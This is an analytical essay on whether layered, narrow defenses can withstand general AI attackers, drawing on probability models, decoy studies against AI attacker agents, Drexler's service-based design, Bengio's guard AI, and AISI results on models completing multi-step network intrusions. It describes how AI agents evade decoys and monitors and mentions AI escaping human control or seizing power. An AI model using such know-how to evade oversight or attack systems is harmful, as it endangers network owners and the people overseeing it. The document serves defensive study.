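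Let p be the probability that one defense fails to stop an attack, n the number of defenses and N the number of attacks. If the defenses fail independently, an attack gets past all of them with probability p^n and fails with probability 1 - p^n. All N attacks fail with probability (1 - p^n)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N.

In one of Lohn's examples, ten defenses that each fail 43% of the time face five attacks. Each attack has a 0.43^10, or about 0.0216%, chance of getting through all ten. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is about 0.11%, compared with 94% if there were only one such defense.

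When p^n is very small, L is approximately N × p^n. Each additional defense then multiplies the number of attacks the defender can face at the same risk by 1/0.43, or about 2.3, so that number grows exponentially with the number of defenses. By this formula, 25 defenses would keep the risk below 0.1% against a million attacks, and 41 would do so against a trillion.

Lohn used the same failure rate for every defense, which he points out is the worst case for a given average failure rate. Two layers that each fail half the time let 25% of attacks through. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but only 9% get through. A strong layer can therefore make up for a weak one on the same route, but not for a weak defense in another domain, because the attacker can choose to attack there instead.

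### Attackers who are faster than the defender

Some layers are there only to slow an attacker down until the defender notices. In Lohn's model of these layers, the chance of getting past n of them unnoticed is e^(-λτn), where λ is the rate at which the defender detects an attacker working on a layer and τ is the time the attacker needs to get past it. If λτ = 1, an attacker gets past each layer unnoticed about 37% of the time, and with 21 layers the chance that even one of a million attacks gets through unnoticed is below 0.1%.

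If both sides become ten times faster, λτ stays the same, although attackers have time for more attempts. If only attackers become ten times faster, λτ falls to 0.1, and a single attack has a 12% chance of getting past all 21 layers. The defender would need about ten times as many layers to restore the old level of safety. Adding layers therefore works much better against more attacks than against faster ones.

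In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, Bianco thinks AI attackers will still have to get through every stage of an attack without setting off an alarm, and may leave more traces than a careful person would. But he expects defenders to have minutes to respond, rather than days or hours. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports a case from the security company Palo Alto Networks in which an attacker used AI to breach a company's network in under ten hours, which would have taken several people about two weeks.

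Lohn is less sure that AI will change the relative speed of the two sides. An attacker who sends a fraudulent email still has to wait for someone to read it, and a disk takes just as long to encrypt whether a person or an AI gives the command. Many attackers work slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

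Quick responses don't necessarily require general AI. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) connected a fake login page to a program that blocked anyone who used it. In a scripted test, the attacker already had a valid key to the protected records but lost access about 0.3 seconds after trying the fake login. A legitimate user completed all 100 of its requests. This is only one run in a small test system, but the program acted far faster than a person could, without understanding the attack.

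### Attackers who learn

An attacker who fails may still learn something. In another version of Lohn's model, a layer stays open to an attacker who has broken through it. The attacker keeps trying until every layer is open, but each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. A defender who notices removes the attacker and repairs all the layers.

If each attempt on a layer succeeds with probability p, the attacker fails (1 - p)/p times on average before breaking through. If the defender notices each failed attempt with probability d, Lohn puts one attacker's chance of opening all n layers unnoticed at

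(1 - d)^(n(1 - p)/p).

In Lohn's example, an attacker must break through 15 layers. Each layer takes 20 attempts on average, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The attacker therefore fails 19 times per layer, or 285 times in total. The chance of staying unnoticed throughout is 0.95^285, about one in 2.2 million. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 4.4%.

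This is too optimistic if some attackers are luckier than others. Lohn's formula gives every attacker the average number of failures, but if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, some attackers will break a layer on their first or second try. The chance of breaking one layer before the defender notices is then

p / (1 - (1 - p)(1 - d)) = 0.05 / 0.0975,

or about 51%. The chance of doing this 15 times in a row is about 0.000045, so four or five of the 100,000 attackers would succeed on average, and the risk of at least one breach would be about 99%. Lohn doesn't make this calculation, but it leaves his main point intact, because seven more layers would bring the risk back down to about 4%.

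More seriously, attackers may be able to practice where the defender can't see them. Bejtlich argued in *The Problem with Automated Defenses* (2009) that automated defenses are the easiest to penetrate, because an intruder can try them repeatedly. Someone who buys the same antivirus program as the victim can test attacks on it without alerting the victim. Layers that many companies buy from the same supplier may therefore protect less than Lohn's model suggests, though a cryptographic signature check doesn't have this weakness.

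### Layers in many domains

Lohn's model has one target, but his formula is easy to combine with the earlier one for many domains. Neither he nor the people who make the breadth argument do this, so the following figures are only an illustration. If each of k domains has m independent layers, and each layer fails with probability p, a domain fails with probability p^m. The chance that at least one domain fails is

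1 - (1 - p^m)^k.

This is Lohn's formula with domains in place of attacks. The table uses 50 domains and rather poor layers that each fail 20% of the time.

| Layers in each domain | Chance that a given domain fails | Chance that at least one of 50 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 4% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 1.6% |

To keep the total risk at a small value L, the defender needs about log(k/L) / log(1/p) layers in each domain, so the number of layers per domain grows with the logarithm of the number of domains. With these layers, adding one to each domain offsets a fivefold increase in domains, so 250 domains with six layers each have the same 1.6% risk as 50 domains with five. More attempts have the same effect as more domains. If each of the 50 domains faces 1,000 independent attacks, ten layers in each keep the risk at about 0.5%.

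This weakens the claim that a large attack surface makes defense hopeless, but the defender still has to build layers in every domain. Going from 50 domains to 250 raises the total number of layers from 250 to 1,500, which is a lot of work even if every layer is a simple tool.

The defender also has to know which domains exist. If 49 domains have five layers each but the defender overlooks a fiftieth and leaves it with only one, the total risk rises from 1.6% to about 21%. If the fiftieth has no layers, the 245 layers in the other domains don't help against an attacker who finds it. Layers are therefore a good reply to the premise that one success is enough, but not to the premise that narrow tools cover only what their makers foresaw.

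### One flaw that opens every layer

All these calculations multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. A company might protect its records with a malware scanner, a firewall and a limit on downloads, but let the same administrator change the settings of all three. Anyone who steals that administrator's login can turn them all off. This is a common-cause failure, and adding a fourth tool under the same login wouldn't prevent it.

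*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, explains how a small common cause can become the main risk. Let q_cc be the probability that one cause defeats two barriers together, and let q_1 and q_2 be the probabilities that they fail separately when this doesn't happen. The chance that both fail is

q_cc + (1 - q_cc) × q_1 × q_2.

If two barriers each fail independently 1% of the time, both fail together one time in 10,000. A common cause that defeats both 0.1% of the time raises that to about 11 times in 10,000. If the common cause occurs 1% of the time, the chance of total failure can't fall below 1%, no matter how many layers the defender adds.

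In the example with 50 domains, the risk depends on how many domains a common cause affects. If each domain has its own flaw of this kind, with a 1% chance of opening all of that domain's layers, the chance of losing at least one domain is at least 39.5%. This is the same as for 50 domains with a single 99% reliable defense each, so the extra layers can't reduce the risk below that figure. If one flaw instead opens every layer in all 50 domains, the minimum is only 1%, but the defender then loses every domain at once.

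The usual remedy is to make the layers different. The paper on the collider recommends barriers that measure different things, use different technology or draw on different power sources. Having different makers build the layers is not enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's classic experiment comparing programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by 23 AI models in three programming languages, and again found that many failures coincided.

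There are few measurements of how often layered defenses against AI miss the same attacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested programs that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Two AI checkers each missed 10.5% of harmful actions. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% of harmful actions should have gotten past both, but 5.2% did. Only 1.3% got past both an AI checker and a set of fixed rules, close to the rate expected if their errors were independent. A defender may therefore get much less protection from adding a second AI checker than from adding a simpler tool of a different kind. However, the test didn't include attackers trying to get past both checkers, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

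### Do decoys catch AI attackers?

Decoys are a cheap way to make an attacker's steps more visible. A decoy might be a file of fake passwords or a server that does nothing useful. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so if anyone does, the defender has good reason to suspect an attack.

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from Horizon3, which sells security products, describes a study by its researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They gave 21 AI models 174 samples of the kind of information an attacker sees when exploring a system, such as lists of files and records of web traffic, and asked the models what they would attack. The models chose to attack traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human hackers in an earlier study. Even when a model identified something as a trap in its reasoning, it still chose to attack it 73% of the time.

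The models were also better than people at finding real weaknesses, with 77.6% correct compared with 44%. Both differences could partly have the same cause, since anyone who marks more things as worth attacking will hit more traps and more real weaknesses. In the human study, decoys made people 22% less likely to attack real weaknesses, but Horizon3 found no such effect on AI. Against AI, the decoys would have warned a defender but not protected the real target.

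The study tested the models' judgment more than their behavior. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered a single prompt without tools or memory, and that the test covered only the first stage of an attack, when the attacker looks around the target.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports a more realistic test, though Tracebit sells decoys. AI agents had two hours to exploit real weaknesses in a cloud computing account. With only ordinary decoys present, 70 of 71 runs reached at least one objective. When Tracebit added nine other kinds of trap, only 13 of 70 did. The added traps also slowed the agents. After five minutes, 41 of the 71 runs with ordinary decoys had reached an objective, but none of the 70 with added traps had. Unlike in Horizon3's test, deception drew attackers away from real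 targets. For example, several models left real targets alone after reading a fake report that called those targets decoys.

But the strongest attackers matter most, and OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in 8 of its 10 runs against all the traps. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, whereas Horizon3 found that they fell for bait about as readily as other models.

The attacker's knowledge of decoys may matter even more. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) compared AI attackers that differed only in their instructions. Attackers whose instructions explained the signs of a decoy correctly identified 97% of the decoys, and the others identified 19%. Cordeiro and colleagues note that earlier successes with decoys, including those in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, were against attackers without this knowledge. An attacker doesn't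 need broad abilities to acquire it, since the relevant facts all come from one field.

Ghifiardi tested what decoys add beyond ordinary repairs. A small AI model tried to steal records from a system that leaked a real key, and succeeded in all 20 runs. After Ghifiardi removed the leak, it failed in all 20. When he put a fake key where the leak had been, the model also failed every time, but the fake key exposed it in 19 of the 20 runs. In an earlier test, a different model ignored decoys placed elsewhere and went straight for the real key. Decoys seem to work best where the attacker has to look, and they don't replace fixing the weakness.

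Decoys can also catch the wrong agent. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. As more companies give AI agents ordinary work, an agent's use of a decoy will be weaker evidence of an attack. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse, such as blocking one user for 15 minutes.

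## Many specialized services instead of one general agent

Layers and decoys protect only the domains where someone has set them up. Advocates of specialized services agree that any fixed set of tools will have gaps, so they accept much of the breadth argument. But they think a collection of services can cover every domain without containing a general agent, as long as it can add new services as needed.

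*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents the best-known version of this idea. Drexler objects to the habit of imagining advanced AI as one mind with its own goals. People want AI to do particular things, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, which he calls services. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), many task-focused services can together do anything a general AI could.

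### How the services reach every domain

The most important service in Drexler's model develops new services. It works out what people want, designs and trains a system to provide it, tests that system, and improves it after people have used it. An AGI, as people usually imagine it, would do all this by changing itself. In Drexler's model, the system that builds a tool is separate from the tool, so people can test the tool before using it and have independently built AI systems look for its faults.

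Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS is "effectively equivalent" to the "G" in AGI, so he is not claiming that narrow AI is enough. The collection of services is general as a whole, even though most of the services in it are not.

He pictures all possible tasks as a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers part of it. Broader services are larger tiles, and gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet. A second layer of larger tiles lies beneath the first and represents systems that can train a new service on demand. A third layer, below that, represents research systems that can look for new designs and training methods. A task that falls through a gap lands on a lower layer, which can handle it but needs more time, data and computing power.

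This means a defender can fill gaps in its services, but only after a delay. Suppose it takes two days to build and test a new service. That may be soon enough against a fraud that unfolds over a month, but the attacker who used AI to breach a company's network in under ten hours would have finished long before the service was ready. A defender who relies on new services therefore has to build many of them before anyone attacks.

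### Preparing before the attacker arrives

Drexler argues that the world need not fall to a hostile superintelligent agent, because "in a prepared world, mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers." He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superpower. An agent has a superpower in hacking, for example, only if it is far better at hacking than the rest of the world combined. An agent could be enormously capable by today's standards and still lack any superpower, because others might be just as capable.

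He expects very capable services to appear before such agents do, because the services would grow out of the gradual automation of AI research. Defenders could then prepare without opposition, in four steps.

1. AI systems compete to design attacks and defenses. Their simulations make generous assumptions about what attackers can do, but give the defenders far more resources.
2. Defenders install the defenses that worked, with more equipment and computing power than they seem to need.
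3. They monitor untrusted people and systems closely enough to set an upper limit on the physical harm these could do.
4. They act against threats early, if necessary by restricting the physical resources that untrusted people and systems may have.

The third step is a good defense against an attacker who invents new weapons, because defenders don't have to foresee the weapon if they know the attacker lacks the materials and machines to build anything dangerous. This works much like a chokepoint, though it requires a lot of surveillance.

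Drexler calls his account an abstract sketch, and he leaves aside whether people would accept the surveillance or agree on who should run it. He also writes about agents that try to dominate the world by physical means, so the four steps don't protect against an AI that persuades people to hand over power. His example of software that nobody can hack is seL4, whose proof doesn't cover flaws in the hardware it runs on.

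The order of events matters most, because defenders can't prepare unopposed if dangerous agents arrive first or develop alongside the defenses. Drexler admits that the same services could help people build dangerous agents, and he thinks someone will probably build AGI unless others prevent it.

### What changed with language models

Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. By 2023 a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, and he revised parts of his argument. He had claimed a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because it would have to fit every ability into one system. He came to think that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened this claim, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed.

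He kept the rest of the model. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs with further training and instructions, so he concluded that general ability makes specialization easier. He also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. These services would come to do the work of an obedient general agent but be easier to monitor and correct.

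A defender's fraud checker and malware analyst might be the same language model, specialized by different instructions and permissions. Each has a narrow job but broad knowledge, and they may share the same blind spots. A trick that fools the model in one job could then fool it in the other, which would be a common-cause failure.

### Defenders that are general but don't act alone

Other researchers want to keep broad knowledge and give up some autonomy. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, sees the main danger in systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. He would forbid that combination and build "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties or has it only to a limited degree. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he describes systems made of many parts and cites Drexler's model as an example.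 None of the parts would come close to AGI, and only the whole, under strict human control, would be both highly general and highly capable.

Aguirre thinks society has an enormous attack surface and that protecting it will take government-scale investment. He proposes a national effort to make software provably secure, with AI tools rewriting existing code. He admits that robust defenses against widely available AI don't exist yet, and he would restrict the release of powerful models in the meantime.

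Aguirre's footnotes show that the three properties are hard to separate, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. Even a seemingly narrow task like driving requires extensive knowledge of the world to be done safely enough. As a compromise, Aguirre imagines using half of a computing budget to train a general model and the other half to make it extremely good at a few tasks. A defensive tool built this way would have superhuman skill in its own field and nearly human judgment outside it.

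Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but would have very little ability to act and would pursue no goals. One part would produce theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. The system would keep no memory between questions.

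A Scientist AI could guard an AI agent. Before the agent acts, the guard estimates the probability that the action would break a safety rule under each plausible reading of the rule. If any of these probabilities is above a set limit, the guard blocks the action. This could stop a company's own agent from doing harm, but a criminal has no reason to install a guard on their agent.

Against such a criminal, a Scientist AI would be more useful as an investigator. In the cloned-voice case, someone could ask it how likely it is that the phone call, the password reset and the payments were all part of one fraud. Because it has no memory, the question would have to include all three events. The AI would supply the broad knowledge, but a person or another program would have to know when to ask.

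Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using a general Scientist AI to produce training data for narrow systems. Developers would choose fields that don't include hacking or persuasion, so that no narrow system could escape human control by itself, however good it became at its job. But if the narrow systems were agents, several with complementary skills might still work together against people.

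Vitalik Buterin thinks the defender doesn't need the best AI in the world. He wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have a slightly weaker AI helping them spot manipulation. An app in Taiwan already does a simple version of this by checking messages on the user's phone. If it takes too long to equip everyone, he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

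Buterin concludes that defense is unrealistic only if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He doesn't estimate how large a lead a defender could tolerate. The tolerable lead probably differs between domains, since a weaker system may check a web address reliably but still fall for a clever argument.

### The advantages of a single agent

None of these proposals removes the best reason for wanting one general agent, which is that it can keep all the evidence in one place, act on every front under one plan, and avoid delays from passing work between systems.

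The first advantage can be very large. Suppose that an attack is under way in one week out of 10,000. A tool notices something that is 20 times as likely during an attack as at other times. That raises the probability of an attack only to about 0.2%, so nobody is likely to respond. But if three such signs appear in three different domains, and they are independent, the odds become

(1/10,000) × 20³ = 0.8,

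which is a probability of about 44%. An agent with access to all three signs would have good reason to investigate, while three separate tools might each do nothing.

However, this advantage comes from having all the evidence in one place, and specialized services can achieve that by sharing their data. If each service writes what it notices in a common record, a short program can multiply the odds. The services have to record weak signs as well as alarms, because none of these signs would set off an alarm by itself. Someone or something must also recognize that the signs might belong to the same attack.

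Common protocols, or agreed formats for exchanging information, can make handovers quicker. Connecting every pair of 50 services separately takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 connections. Only 50 are needed if the services all use the same format and send their messages through a dispatcher, a program that assigns each task to a service.

Drexler also replies that even a very capable agent would have to divide its work. Running a chemical company requires chemists and accountants, but the person who coordinates them needs only a little of what each knows. He argues that putting a complex task inside one system hides the division of labor but doesn't remove it. In a translation system he describes, one component sends each piece of a sentence to a few "experts" chosen from thousands, which specialized during training without anyone assigning them subjects.

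That argument is convincing for ordinary work, where most specialists can do their jobs without much information about each other's work. It is less so for defense, because an attacker can choose steps that look harmless to each specialist and can be recognized as an attack only when viewed together.

Planning is also harder to divide. One service might shut down a server while another is using it to trace the attacker. A person could settle such conflicts, but only as fast as a person can read and decide. Aguirre's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a military commander who faces an enemy with AI-assisted command and gradually leaves more decisions to AI. Eventually the commander may do little more than click "yes, go ahead". The same pressure to keep up would lead the owner of many services to let the dispatcher settle conflicts and make plans.

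### Is the dispatcher a general AI?

A dispatcher that handles tasks from every domain needs broad knowledge, but it can be shallow. An emergency operator needs to tell a fire from a burglary without knowing how to put out the fire. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, so that similar ones are close together, and sending each task to the nearest service. When he wrote, a search program could already find the 100 closest matches among more than 10 million items in milliseconds, and Alibaba was using it to recommend products. The dispatcher is therefore general in breadth, though it could be much less capable than the services it directs.

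Adapting to the unforeseen is harder, because some service will always be the closest match to a request, even when none is suitable. The call with the cloned voice resembled an ordinary request for a new password, so a simple dispatcher would probably have sent it to the service that resets passwords. A good dispatcher must recognize that a request doesn't fit any existing service and pass it to the service that develops new ones, which then does most of the adapting. The collection therefore needs the full ability to adapt, and the dispatcher's part, recognizing a poor fit, is the hardest to test in advance.

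A dispatcher can do without autonomous action, but not the other kinds of generality. It can pass on information without having permission to freeze an account or switch off a server, while each service acts within its own limits. But a dispatcher that also remembers earlier events, plans several steps ahead and can order the services to carry out its plan is a general agent. Turning a dispatcher into one might take little work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that someone could turn even a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question.

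Drexler's design therefore contains general AI in one sense, as he says. But it avoids giving one system all three abilities, and its owners would have to keep choosing to separate them even when a more powerful dispatcher would be faster.

### One attack against both designs

A hypothetical attack on a city combines disease, hacking and persuasion, the three fields that Buterin considers. The attacker spreads a rumor that the air filters in schools make children ill, and many schools turn them off. The attacker then changes the software at the city's sewage monitoring laboratory so that its reports leave out unfamiliar genetic sequences, and releases a new virus. The city has services that check rumors, protect computers, study the sewage data and track illness, but no tool for detecting false health data.

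| Stage | Many services | One general agent | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rumor spreads | The rumor checker warns schools that it is false | The agent warns them | Knowledge of persuasion and air filters |
| The attacker changes the laboratory's software | A signature check rejects the change, if the laboratory has one | The same check works | No AI |
| Clinics report many coughs, but the sewage data look normal | The dispatcher has to connect the two reports | The agent compares them directly | Breadth |
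| The city needs a way to find false data | The development service builds and tests a new tool | The agent works out a method itself | Adaptation |
| The city responds | Services restart filters and send samples to another laboratory, within their permissions | The agent does both under one plan | Autonomy, if people would be too slow |

Without a signature check, the designs differ most when the clinics' reports contradict the sewage data. The sewage service is working correctly on false data, and the clinics' service has no information about the laboratory. If the dispatcher doesn't connect their findings, the city may keep believing that the illness is an ordinary cold. A general agent is more likely to notice the contradiction, but only if it has access to both sets of data.

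The general agent may also find the false data sooner. If the development service takes two days longer and infections double every three days, the delay leaves the city with about 59% more infections (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59). That is a serious harm, but the city could prevent some of the extra infections by restarting the filters while the development service works. Restarting them requires very little autonomy, since a program that only has permission to control filters can't do much else.

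After that, the city needs a vaccine, and speed helps the defender much less. Bengio and his colleagues use a similar case to argue that even friendly superintelligent systems might not protect people from a hostile one. An AI might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and production could still take months or years, whether the city had one general agent or a hundred services.

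## Whether catastrophic attacks need skills from several domains

The attacker in the imaginary city was good at biology, hacking and persuasion. Many real attackers need only one skill, so they don't have to combine skills across domains. If the worst attacks also need only one skill, the second premise of the breadth argument matters much less, and a narrow defense could match a narrow offense.

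### Offense with a single purpose

A voice-cloning program can imitate a finance director, but it can't decide whom to call or what to do with a stolen password. A company can counter it with an equally narrow rule that staff must hang up and call the director's usual number before resetting anything. The rule works no matter how good the imitation is, unless the attacker also controls that number.

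Automated scanning for known flaws is narrow too. In October 2026, cybersecurity firms disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70% of the world's websites. The Straits Times reports that hacking attempts then surged into the millions, though it is unclear whether the attackers used AI. A website's owner could stop attacks on those flaws by installing the update quickly, which requires no knowledge of any other domain.

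A narrow service can do widespread damage. Criminals with little programming skill used AI to build EvilTokens, a platform that sold other hackers help with fraudulent emails. Within six months it had affected 10,000 organizations in 120 countries. Because the customers shared one platform, Microsoft and its partners could act against all of them at once by disrupting it.

Chemistry and biology have single-purpose tools as well. A program that predicts which molecules are toxic can help a chemist make a drug safer or look for a poison. Protein design programs can disguise a known toxin, and Microsoft used them this way to test DNA screening. A RAND index assesses the risk of AI tools that could enable biological weapons. But these programs produce only designs, and someone still has to make the substance and use it.

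### Attacks that join several domains

That gap between a design and a weapon is the main reason to think that causing the worst harms takes skills from several domains. To cause a pandemic, an attacker would have to obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and avoid the police. The takeover that otto.barten and Martin imagine also requires several skills. A general AI could supply whichever of these skills the attacker lacks.

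Adding a domain to an attack can help either side, depending on whether the attacker must succeed in every domain or only one. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of hacking a laboratory and an independent 50% chance of growing a virus. A plan that requires both works 25% of the time, and the defender can stop it at either step. But if hacking and persuasion are two separate ways to get a city's air filters switched off, each with an independent 50% chance of working, the attacker needs only one and succeeds 75% of the time.

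Whether the attacker's AI is narrow or general is a separate question from whether the attack crosses domains, so there are four cases.

| | The attack stays in one domain | The attack joins several domains |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker has narrow AI** | Scanning for a known flaw. A narrow defense, such as an update, can be enough. | A cloned voice, a stolen login and several small payments. A person joins the steps, and defenders have to share what they notice. |
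| **The attacker has general AI** | An AI agent takes over a company's network. The defense may have to adapt and act fast, but only in software. | An AI uses hacking and persuasion to get control of a weapon. The defense may need breadth, adaptation and speed, unless it can guard a chokepoint. |

A general attacker doesn't call for a general defense if it attacks in only one domain. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, thinks that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. A general system may therefore be the best hacker available, but the people defending a network against it still don't need to know any biology. If the attacker can choose the domain, each domain needs a strong defense, but these defenses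 can be separate.

The breadth argument is strongest when a general attacker combines skills from several domains, because each defender may see only a harmless-looking part of the attack. But a narrow defense can still stop the attack by blocking any one necessary step.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an attack has s steps and the attacker gets each one right with probability r, independently of the others. The whole attack then succeeds with probability r^s. For an attack with 32 steps, that is about 19% if r is 95% and about 72% if r is 99%.

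| Reliability at each step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

A long chain of steps gives the defender more chances to stop an attack, and an unreliable attacker will often fail at some step even without interference. Length protects the defender much less when the attacker is reliable. Increasing the number of steps from eight to 64 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 66% to 3.8% if each step succeeds 95% of the time, but only from 99% to 94% if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time.

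An attacker can become more reliable by recovering from mistakes. If an attacker who succeeds at each step 95% of the time can retry each failed step once, the success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and the 32-step attack succeeds about 92% of the time. A defender who notices the first failure may be able to prevent the retry.

If defenders can detect an attack, its length helps them even when the attacker is reliable. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the attacker has a 99% chance of completing each one. The attack succeeds 72% of the time. If each step also has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, and one alarm is enough for the defender to stop the attack, the success rate falls to 14%. A test that measures only whether an AI can complete the steps doesn't account for the risk of detection.

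By the same formula, a general AI might be very useful to a specialist. A skilled hacker might have a 99% chance of completing each of 31 steps but only a 10% chance at one step that requires laboratory work, which is outside the hacker's field. The whole attack then has about a 7% chance of success. If an AI raised the chance at the laboratory step alone to 95%, the attack would succeed about 70% of the time.

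### AISI's test networks

The most detailed evidence on long attacks comes from AISI's cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges. One requires a 32-step attack on a company's network, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power the models used during an attack improved their results by a similar amount, with no sign of a plateau.

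In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* stated that AI still could not reliably carry out long cyberattacks without people. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, the report described agents that gave irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. This was a fair description of the models at the time, but newer models soon did much better.

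In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack, which runs from scouting the network to taking full control of it, would take a person 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over all its attempts.

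A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% success rate would imply about 96.3% success on each step, and a 60% rate about 98.4%. A small improvement at each step can therefore double the success rate of the whole attack. With only ten attempts each, some of the difference between three and six could be luck.

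The new version of Mythos Preview also completed the industrial range, which the earlier version had failed to complete, but only in three of ten attempts. It did worse on this seven-step range than on the 32-step one. By the same formula, it got each of the seven steps right about 84% of the time. The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's difficulty, because one hard step can stop an attacker more often than dozens of easy ones.

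Neither range had active defenders or defensive software. The models began with access to the network and faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The tests were good evidence of how reliably models could complete a chain, but they didn't measure whether the models could do it unnoticed.

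### A harder network

AISI then built ranges with better security. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the hardest of these, which has no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so these results don't prove near-perfect reliability, but they are far better than three out of ten on a much easier network.

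The models had to take administrative control of the research section of a fictional company's network, starting without login details and working out their own methods. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. They used cryptography and knowledge of how operating systems work internally. A typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

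This attack required the ability to adapt and to act autonomously, which are two of the three things people mean by "general". It also required broad knowledge of computing, but no knowledge of biology, and there were no real users to persuade. A defender would need, at most, comparable abilities in software.

The network had automated protection on its computers, so the test partly pitted narrow defenses against a general attacker, and the attacker won. But the network had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well on simulated computers. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services directly, when they should have had to break into other computers first. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to start some attacks outside the network and others inside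 it.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. He also said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

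Haigh's advice is mostly a list of narrow measures. He wants organizations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix flaws within hours and use passkeys, a form of phishing-resistant login. He also wants them to watch continuously for intruders, where adaptation is more important than in the other measures. He thinks the tools to stop both conventional and AI-driven attacks already exist, and that using them has become more urgent.

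### Where the models fail

An average over a whole attack can hide the steps at which models usually fail. In a study released in August 2026, the security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten leading models at different stages of an attack. All ten broke into the test system, which Ensign called a trivial task. At least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently, according to The Straits Times. This supports the idea behind layered defense, since an attacker who gets in may still fail at a later stage.

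However, the finding is only partly reassuring, because an attacker will try to use one of the better models. AISI's ranges mostly test the later stages, and the best models now complete all of those stages on the ranges. Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will become about as good at hacking as Astra.

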